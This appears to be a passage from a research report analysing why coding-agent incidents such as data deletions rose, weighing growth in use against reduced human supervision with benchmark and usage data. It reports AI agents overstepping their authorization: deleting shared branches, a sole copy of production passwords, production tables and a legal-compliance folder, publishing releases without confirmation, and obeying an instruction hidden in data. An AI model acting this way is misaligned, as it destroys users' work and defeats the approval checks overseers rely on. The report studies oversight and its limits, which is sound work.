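The formula turns each catch rate into the increase in damage that would follow from removing the check:

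| Who or what checks the action | Share caught | Dangerous actions getting through if the check disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 times as many |
| Paid testers, overall | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 45.0% | 1.8 times |
| People approving a personal assistant's every action | 59.6% | 2.5 times |
| Volunteers with a statement of consequences | 75.8% | 4.1 times |
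| Auto mode's classifier, on the paid testers' commands | 89% | 9.1 times |

The higher human catch rates come from two experiments that gave people good reason to be suspicious. Half of the requests were unsafe in one, and 7 of 18 went too far in the other. The paid testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent. Neither of the other two experiments used developers working on their own projects, so it is still unknown how often an alert professional guarding a live database would catch a dangerous action.

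In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The survey cannot show that inspecting diffs caused this, because developers who are already careful may be more likely to inspect them.

Careful review also takes time. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the prompt that stated the consequences. At those speeds, 50 prompts would take about 13 minutes with the first and 28 with the second. Few people will spend half an hour reading commands that are almost all harmless, but reading the two or three that touch production data would take less than two minutes.

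## Does being able to ask or be interrupted prevent damage?

A person who follows a run can approve actions, answer the agent's questions and stop the run. The agent's software shows a permission prompt whenever its rules require one, whether or not the model has detected a problem. But the agent asks a question only if the model detects that it is missing something, and the person can prevent damage by stopping the run only if they see the danger in time.

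### Cleaning up old branches

The request "clean up old branches", from Anthropic's incident log, illustrates how asking a question could prevent damage. Suppose the agent finds 40 branches on the shared server. "Old" could mean that the work is already part of the main code, or that nobody has touched the branch for months, and the user may mean only the copies on their own machine. If the agent notices the ambiguity, it can ask, "Just your local copies, or the ones on the server too?" If the user says they meant only the local copies, the agent can leave the shared branches alone.

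Now suppose that one branch is called "payments-old" and holds a colleague's unfinished work. The agent takes the name as proof that nobody needs the branch, so it doesn't ask the user, even though the user is there to answer. The Gemini CLI agent likewise showed no uncertainty when it moved Gupta's files into a folder that did not exist.

A question can also fail to reveal the agent's mistake. If the agent asks, "Shall I delete the 14 stale branches?" and one of them is not stale, the user has to catch the error, just as they would with a permission prompt. They may not know about the colleague's work either.

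### When agents ask

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice this kind of gap. It used 69 tasks in software and server operations, such as deleting stale branches, with 32 versions of each request. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or production system. The agents ran with confirmation switched off.

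Agents usually guessed when a request was ambiguous. When the request used a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several things, they acted in 59.5% of runs, and 75.1% of those runs hit a wrong target. When the request named a single target, they acted in 70.9% of runs, and 9.6% of those runs hit a wrong target.

The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage hardly affected how often they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% of those where it would spread, whereas a careful colleague would hesitate longer over a shared server.

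More questions did not always mean less damage. The experiment ran two of its models in two different products each, which allows a comparison with the model held constant. (OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.)

| Model | Product | Runs that ended in a question | Runs that overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% | 27.0% |
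| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 1.7% | 46.3% |

DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked and overstepped most often, as one would expect. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode and overstepped equally often in both. It completed the task safely in 15.5% of runs in Codex, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode, and ended fewer runs in Codex with only a plan or a dry run. The extra questions seem to have come in runs that would have ended harmlessly anyway. These are older models, and newer ones may be better at choosing when to ask.

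Data from real use do not settle whether being able to ask or be interrupted prevents damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that Digital Watch summarized, analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But complex tasks are not necessarily the dangerous ones, since a one-line command can delete a branch.

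The company also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather test results or diagnostic information. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval. These last two are the kinds of questions that could save the branches. Another 12% were to request missing credentials or access, which the PocketOS agent searched for on its own.

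Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The study counts the questions Claude asked, so it cannot measure how many Claude should have asked but didn't.

### What an answer adds

An agent that stops to ask does no damage while it waits, but if nobody is there to reply, the work stays unfinished. In the tests by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, a run that ended in a question left the task undone and the branches in place.

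Unattended runs become more dangerous in this respect only if something stops the agent from asking or answers its question automatically. The owner of an overnight job might add "use your best judgment and don't stop" because nobody will be there to answer. Auto mode has a similar effect because it encourages the agent to keep working, whether or not the user is present.

A person's reply helps the agent finish the job on the right target. An experiment in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much such information helps. It ran 76 tasks in Claude Code, each with two versions of the request. The versions were identical except that only one stated what the agent was authorized to do.

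With GLM-4.6, the agent overstepped in none of the 76 tasks when it had the statement and in 13 (17.1%) when it did not. Without the statement, the number rose from 3 to 12 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3 to 16 with MiniMax-M2.7. The statement gave the agent, in advance, the answers a well-informed user would have given if asked. A real user can answer only the questions the agent asks, so a person at the keyboard would probably prevent fewer oversteps than the statement did.

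The researchers chose the 76 tasks by hand. The effect was much smaller in their main set of 500, where they also varied the wording, the files and other details. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of tasks when nothing marked the boundary and in 11.8% when the request stated it. That gap of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Claude Code and OpenHands

Qu, Zhang and colleagues used OVEREAGER-BENCH, the main set of 500 tasks, for about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The researchers applied fixed rules to a log of each run and to the files before and after to determine whether the agent had overstepped. Oversteps include reading private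 files and changing settings as well as deleting things.

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent. Qu, Zhang and colleagues describe OpenHands as an "ask-to-continue" framework, meaning it is designed to stop and check with the user. The roughly 25-fold difference does not by itself show that having someone to ask makes an agent safer.

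But no user was there to ask, and the researchers had switched off interactive confirmation in all four products, including OpenHands' own confirmation mode. The paper does not explain what happened when an agent asked the user a question. The ratio therefore compares two products running unattended. They differ in their built-in instructions, their tools and how they decide that a task is finished, any of which could affect how far an agent goes.

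OpenHands probably did not avoid damage by stopping early to ask questions. That should have lowered its completion rate, but across the three models run with both tools, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9%.

OpenHands did not always stop when it should have, either. In one run with GLM-4.6, the user asked for a cleanup and said what was out of bounds. The agent decided that a folder called "legacy" was a temporary leftover and deleted it. The folder contained a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the owner had to keep for legal compliance. As in the "payments-old" case, the agent did not ask first because it was sure it was right.

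In a repeat of the benchmark, OpenHands overstepped in 20% of its runs on cleanup tasks and Claude Code in 8%, although OpenHands had the better overall record. There were only 25 cleanup tasks, but they resemble the accidental deletions in the news more closely than the other tasks do.

The 27.7% is also uncertain because it may rest on far fewer than 500 runs. In the paper's detailed results, 8.8% of those runs set off at least one trap that the researchers rated critical. That would be 44 of 500 runs, but the results list only 14 critical hits in total. The two figures would fit a sample of about 160 runs.

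### The reversal in SNARE

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, reversed the ranking. It tested four products with five models each, in 10,000 runs total, and found oversteps in 19.5% of the runs. OpenHands was the worst of the four products.

| Model | Claude Code, OVEREAGER-BENCH | OpenHands, OVEREAGER-BENCH | Claude Code, SNARE | OpenHands, SNARE |
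|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.7% | 1.1% | 19.6% | 42.8% |
| MiniMax (M2.7, then M2) | 11.8% | 0.2% | 23.2% | 33.0% |
| GLM (4.6, then 5) | 12.8% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 57.2% |

Qu, Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher rates. First, SNARE counts any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked, so it catches damage that the older rules missed. It also counts harmless scratch files, which may raise the rates of products that tend to leave files behind. Second, SNARE chooses more of the kinds of task on which a given agent has already overstepped. It also adds pressure to many requests, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes". Its rates therefore measure how often the researchers could provoke an overstep, and ordinary work would produce fewer.

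With the same model, the ratio between the two products was 25 in OpenHands' favor on one benchmark and about 2 against it on the other. Whichever benchmark is more accurate, a ratio that depends this much on scoring and task selection can't be used to estimate how much a person's presence reduces damage.

In SNARE, the choice of product accounted for 56.1% of the variation in rates among the 20 combinations of product and model, the choice of model for 20.8%, and particular pairings, such as GLM-5 with OpenHands, for the remaining 23.1%. These shares are based on rates averaged over many tasks, so they don't show how much depends on the task itself. Still, if people switched products between 2025 and 2026, the per-run rate could have changed a great deal without any change in how closely they watched.

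### Would a question have helped?

Real sessions give a better idea of how many problems arise because agents don't ask questions. Tang and colleagues labeled the likely causes of the 16,118 episodes they found in developers' conversations with coding agents. An unclear or incomplete instruction contributed to 15.4% of them, and in 11.1% the agent acted before it had learned enough about the project. Together these cases make up about a quarter of the total, and a question might have helped in many of them.

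In the largest group, 36.5% of cases, the agent received a clear instruction that left it nothing to ask, but failed to follow it. Lemkin's code freeze would belong in this group. In another 26.9%, the conversation did not reveal the cause. Human raters agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

Eleven of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, which is about one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of them, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do. One agent published a release without the confirmation it needed, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. A developer was around to object, at least afterwards, but the agent had not waited for them.

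Tang and colleagues also report that when a conversation showed a problem being resolved, the developer had to correct the agent 91.5% of the time, and the agent corrected itself only 3.0% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence for having a person present than they seem, because the study counted only episodes with a complaint and so mostly missed mistakes that agents noticed and fixed on their own.

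### Instructions not to ask

Some developers in those sessions wanted the work done and found the questions annoying. They had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, and they complained when the agents kept asking.

Others put the instruction in an agent skill, a file of written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs it, for example on how to publish a new version of a program. People share and copy these files widely. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public GitHub projects for instructions that change how much control a person has.

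They found that 5.8% of the skills, about 88,000, contain at least one instruction that loosens this control. In a sample they labeled by hand, 27.4% of such instructions told the agent to skip confirmation and 16.0% told it not to stop. The largest group, 33.9%, told it to use options such as `--yes`, which suppress another program's prompts. Many of these are harmless, such as installing a package without confirmation.

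Of the loosening instructions, 70.1% apply unconditionally, so a line written for automated overnight jobs also stops the agent from asking questions when its user is present and willing to answer. The user may not have chosen this, because few people read every line of a skill they copy, and even those who edit their copies rarely change these lines.

Skills can also make agents more careful, and 16.9% contain an instruction that does. Skills that save or send changes through version control have about twice the odds of containing one, often a rule against overwriting shared history. An agent that loads such a skill before cleaning up branches may be safer than one that doesn't. But about 12,500 skills combine an instruction that makes agents less careful with commands that are destructive, use administrator rights or run a script straight from the internet.

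Sanko and Tian estimate that their search phrases caught only about a third of the loosening instructions, so the true number is probably higher. But the study measures what the files contain, not what agents do. Nobody has counted how often agents load these skills, and agents that ignore clear instructions may ignore the loosening ones too.

### Stopping an agent in time

People do interrupt their agents. In Anthropic's study, users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of other developers' command-line sessions that also found interruptions in 5% of interactions.

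Anthropic interprets the increase as part of the shift from approving steps to monitoring the agent, but also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. More interventions therefore do not prove that people are preventing more damage, because the number may also reflect how much there is to correct.

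Users seem to interrupt Claude mostly to steer its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Stopping a dangerous command is not among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

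To prevent damage, an interruption also has to come quickly. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute can miss a whole turn. A destructive command may take even less time. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, less than the 16 seconds that volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically needed to decide on a conventional approval prompt.

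How much a person watching an agent can save depends on how fast the damage happens. Suppose an agent deletes files at a steady pace and the person watching needs 16 seconds to understand and press stop. If the whole deletion takes ten minutes, they lose about 3% of the files. If it takes one minute, they lose about 27%, and if it takes nine seconds, they lose everything. Watching therefore works best against mistakes that build up over several steps, such as the duplicate resources that Grigorev's agent was creating when he stopped it.

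A delay before deletion takes effect, like the one Railway introduced after the PocketOS incident, means that a late interruption can still prevent damage. If a deleted volume remains recoverable for two days, for example, its owner can cancel the deletion immediately if they were watching the agent, or the next morning if they were asleep.

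## How much comes from growth in use, and how much from less supervision?

Less supervision is the main cause of the rise only if the shift toward unattended runs contributed more to it than growth in the number of runs did. The companies that make coding agents don't publish how many runs there are or how many are unattended, so both numbers have to be estimated from other figures.

### Growth in use

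OpenAI has released the most figures on users. Fortune (2026) reported 1.6 million weekly users of Codex in early March 2026, more than three times as many as a month earlier. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number above 5 million on June 2. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reported that it had reached 20 million by August, but part of that increase may come from a change in what OpenAI counts. The company had merged Codex into ChatGPT, and the internal data behind the 20 million figure combine its coding agents with its agents for other work.

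The number of users is an imperfect measure of the number of runs, because one person may start a single run in a week and another may start hundreds. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's data and found that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. They expect user counts to become less informative as people delegate larger jobs and work with several agents at once. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. But about 40% of Codex turns in early June used no external tool, so those turns were unlikely to delete anything.

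Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Huxiu puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $2.5 billion in February and more than $14 billion in June. Its growth slowed sharply in July, while Codex continued to grow quickly.

GitHub, where programmers share code, also has records of agent activity. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* counts 180,000 public commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code in the week of September 29, 2025, and 2.6 million in the week of March 16, 2026. Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) by agents grew more slowly, from about 4 million in September 2025 to more than 17 million in March 2026, according to Claw Times (2026), which has the figures third-hand from The Information. One run may produce twenty commits or none, and neither count includes work on private code.

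The number of projects that use agents has grown too. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found signs of coding agents in 16% to 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that this share has more than doubled since late 2025. This measure counts each project once, however often an agent works on it, so it misses most of the growth in runs.

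It is harder to tell how much agent use grew in the autumn of 2026. Amplifying (2026) had attributed 136.1 million public commits and pull requests to agents by August 28 and 225.8 million by December 1. The difference implies more than 6 million a week, but Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* warns that large counts can swing by 30% to 40% between measurements, enough to account for most of the increase. Agents' share of new public pull requests did not rise, going from 21% in the August sample to 17.8% in the larger December one.

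Anthropic's revenue is a rougher proxy for growth in use. It rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the later quarter. This revenue comes from chatbots and other products as well as coding agents. Prices also change. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). With that reduction, the same revenue pays for about 1.7 times as many tasks.

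These measures cover different periods, so monthly growth rates make them easier to compare:

| Measure | Period | Growth | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly Codex users | January to June 2026 | More than 5-fold | At least 38% |
| Claude Code's weekly public commits | Late September 2025 to mid-March 2026 | 14-fold | 62% |
| Agents' monthly pull requests | September 2025 to March 2026 | About 4-fold | 27% |
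| Claude Code's annualized revenue | February to June 2026 | More than 5-fold | 54% |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 12-fold | 23% |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimate that incidents reported on X grew by about 47% a month between October 2025 and March 2026. That rate is within the range for growth in use.

### How supervision has changed

The best-known figure on supervision compares users with different amounts of experience and does not measure change over time. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of the gap may exist because people who like to work without approval prompts are more likely to become heavy users.

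The overall share of sessions in which users approve everything can fall while the product is growing, even if every user becomes more permissive with experience. Suppose newcomers approve everything in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If experienced users account for 60% of all sessions, the overall share is 32%. If many newcomers then join and experienced users account for only 30% of sessions, the overall share drops to 26%.

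In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. That falls between the two earlier figures, so it isn't evidence that automatic approval had become much more common since the winter. The measures may differ, though, because users can also get automatic approval by switching to bypass mode later or by writing allow-rules that cover everything the agent does.

Allow-rules show the clearest trend over time. By June, 49.5% of command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic. If that pace had been steady, the share would have doubled in half a year, from about 25% in December 2025. But the share includes users who had written only a single rule.

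Run length has grown mainly among the longest runs. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Someone may be watching during a 45-minute turn, though few people would follow all of it.

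Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users on August 14, 2026, so that change can't have caused the rise in reports over the previous winter, or the near-doubling between June and July that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded. Auto mode also replaces the user's approval with a classifier's check, so the change shouldn't count as a move to unchecked operation.

These figures all concern approval or run length, not whether anyone was present. Heavy use of parallel agents is better evidence that people were absent. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had recently run about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. Someone awake for 16 hours and following one agent at a time could have watched less than a quarter of it. Such users are rare outside OpenAI, where about two-thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week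 studied.

The biggest gap in the data is runs started by a script, which are also the most likely to be unattended. Johnston and colleagues exclude them from their running times, and Anthropic excludes them from its study of sessions, although it calls non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity".

### Putting the figures together

No published figure shows that the unattended share of runs has doubled. The rise from 20% to 40% is an assumption based on the gap between new and experienced users. It is useful because it assumes a large change in behavior, which favors the explanation.

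If attended runs go wrong at rate p_a, unattended runs go wrong r times as often, and a share s of runs is unattended, the average rate across all runs is p_a × [1 + s(r − 1)]. Suppose s rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while p_a and r stay constant. If r is 1.16, the estimated effect of removing an average approver, the average rate rises by 3% (the expression in brackets goes from 1.032 to 1.064). If r is 25, the largest gap between OpenHands and Claude Code, the average rate rises by 83% (from 5.8 to 10.6 in brackets). That gap does not measure the effect of absence and is used here only as a very high test value. However large r is, the average rate cannot more than double, because s only doubles.

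The effects of growth in use and a change in supervision multiply, so a fair way to divide the rise between them is to count doublings. Fourfold growth in runs is two doublings. An 83% increase in the average rate is 0.87 of a doubling, or 30% of the total of 2.87.

| Relative risk of unattended runs | Incidents per run multiplied by | Part of the rise due to the shift, if runs grow 4-fold | Part due to the shift, if runs grow 12-fold |
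|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 1.03 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.29 | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 26% | 17% |
| 25 | 1.83 | 30% | 20% |
| No upper limit | 2 | 33% | 22% |

On these assumptions, growth in use accounts for at least two-thirds of the rise. The shift to less supervision could account for half only if runs had just doubled and r were extremely high. But every measure of output or revenue in the earlier table much more than doubled.

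As a rough check, the count of incidents on X rose 4.9-fold between the study's first and last months, which are four months apart. At the growth rates above, agents' pull requests would have risen about 2.6-fold in that time and Claude Code's commits about 6.9-fold. If runs grew as fast as Claude Code's commits, incidents per run fell by about 30%, leaving no increase for reduced supervision to explain.

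If runs grew in line with pull requests, incidents per run rose about 1.9-fold, which is close to the largest increase that a doubling of the unattended share could produce. But posts discussing this kind of AI behavior also grew 1.7-fold in those months. If greater attention raised the probability of reporting by as much, only a rise of about 10% would remain unexplained. This adjustment may correct for growth in use twice, since people also post more about agents when more people use them. It also cannot single out deletions.

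### Longer runs, extra runs and a lower starting point

One objection to this calculation is that it gives a two-minute run the same weight as an overnight run. Suppose an attended run takes 10 minutes, an unattended run takes two hours, and an agent is equally likely to delete something in any hour, whether or not someone is watching. The unattended run is then about 12 times as likely to involve a deletion, only because it is 12 times as long.

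If unattended runs average 12 times as many incidents as attended ones (r = 12), raising the unattended share from 20% to 40% multiplies incidents per run by 1.69. But the average run also lengthens from 32 minutes to 54, again a factor of 1.69, so incidents per hour of agent work don't change. Someone who measures use in runs would therefore attribute part of the rise in incidents to unattended operation, while someone who measures it in hours would attribute all of it to growth in use.

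Hours of agent work have probably grown faster than runs. According to a model's estimates, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. During the period that Johnston and colleagues studied, daily running time at the 99th percentile grew by about 25% among organizational users and 50% among individuals. The typical Claude Code session is still short, with about four prompts from the user and around 10 actions after each. Comparing incidents per hour rather than per run would therefore probably make unattended operation look less dangerous and growth in use more important.

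A more serious difficulty is that many runs happen only because nobody has to watch them. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has agents do research overnight and return finished code by morning. If an engineer had to watch each run, most would never start, so reduced supervision has caused some of the growth in use.

Suppose again that runs grow from 1 million to 4 million and the unattended share doubles from 20% to 40%. Unattended runs rise from 0.2 million to 1.6 million, making up 1.4 million of the 3 million extra runs. If none of those 1.4 million would have happened if a person had been required to attend, unattended operation is responsible for 47% of the additional incidents even if it is no riskier than attended work, and for 72% if it is three times as risky (r = 3).

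Unattended operation could therefore explain part of the rise by allowing more runs. A person watching those extra runs might have prevented few of the deletions. Requiring someone to watch would have prevented most of them, but by preventing the runs themselves, along with the useful work the agents did. The number of these extra runs is unknown. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which suggests that removing permission prompts adds some work, but far less than a fourfold increase. However, those customers chose auto mode, so it may not account for the whole difference, and the figure doesn't show how many runs start after everyone has gone home.

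The unattended share may also have started far below 20%. Fewer agents could work alone for hours in mid-2025, so perhaps only 2% or 5% of runs were unattended. If the share rose from 5% to 40% and unattended runs were 16 times as risky as attended ones, the shift would have raised incidents as much as a fourfold growth in use. If the share started at 2%, unattended runs would need to be only about 10 times as risky to have the same effect. If it started at 10%, the shift would raise incidents less than fourfold at any relative risk, because the share itself would only have quadrupled.

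The approval experiments give little reason to expect values of r that high. Removing even the most careful reviewers in those experiments would let through only 4.1 times as many unsafe actions. With r at 4.1 and a starting share of 2%, incidents per run would rise only 2.1-fold. But an unattended run also has nobody to answer questions or stop the agent partway, and nobody has measured the combined effect. Less supervision could be the main cause only if the starting share were very low and the relative risk very high, and the published data don't rule that out.

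### Access and backups

Agents may also have become more dangerous because they have access to more systems. An agent with only a copy of the code and no passwords can destroy a few hours of work, but one with credentials for the production system, which customers use, can delete a company's records whether or not someone is watching.

Some evidence suggests that agents now work closer to production. In about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, the share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026. If total sessions quadrupled over that time, these sessions grew sixfold. But as with unattended runs, the change in share can have only a limited effect on average risk per session. An increase from 14% to 21% can raise it by at most half, even if all the risk comes from operating software.

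The effect of wider access within each kind of work has no such low limit. If the share of runs with production credentials rose from 5% to 15%, and only those runs could do serious damage, incidents would triple with no change in supervision. These percentages are invented because nobody has published how many agents hold such credentials or how that number has changed. Wider access is therefore no better documented as a cause of the rise than unattended operation.

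An incident can also depend on both access and missing approval. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approval for individual commands in environments that held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so no data was lost. Nothing in the set-up would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table, but either read-only credentials or an approval step for deletions in production would have. Salomon and colleagues work for a security company and don't offer the case as evidence of how common such set-ups are.

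Kaya and colleagues measured how permissions and backups affect the damage when something goes wrong in a database. In one part of their November 2026 study, a script, not an AI model, made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting too many rows, in four database systems under various permissions. With the minimum backup described in each system's documentation, they could undo every loss of rows they had marked as protected.

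The other part consisted of 9,468 trials in which agents built on six small models carried out tasks in nine database systems. With the standard set-up, permanent loss of protected rows ranged from none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, so a mistaken command is easy to reverse. MySQL might have done better on a real server, because the researchers had cleared a log that can help with recovery. Losses varied about as much by model, from 3.0% to 16.8%.

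In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task was to tidy the production database by removing everything except the tables the application used, and the list of those tables left out the backup. An agent following the request exactly would delete the copy, and a user who had written the request might well have approved the deletion.

Tighter permissions helped less than backups did. Kaya and colleagues tested the restricted set-ups that the databases' makers recommend, which mostly stop an agent from dropping whole tables but let it delete rows. These eliminated the loss of original data on Valkey and Kafka. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, they hardly reduced that loss and mainly protected the backup copy. Agents deleted a third to a little over half of the original data lost on those four systems by following an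 instruction that the researchers had hidden in the data. An agent whose job includes deleting rows needs permission to do so, so permissions alone can't separate the right deletions from the wrong ones.

No person took part in these trials, and larger models may make fewer mistakes, so the study can't show whether access or supervision matters more. But it suggests that where a backup is stored can matter more than which commands the agent may run. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions, the surviving copies were those the hosting companies held, which the agents couldn't reach.
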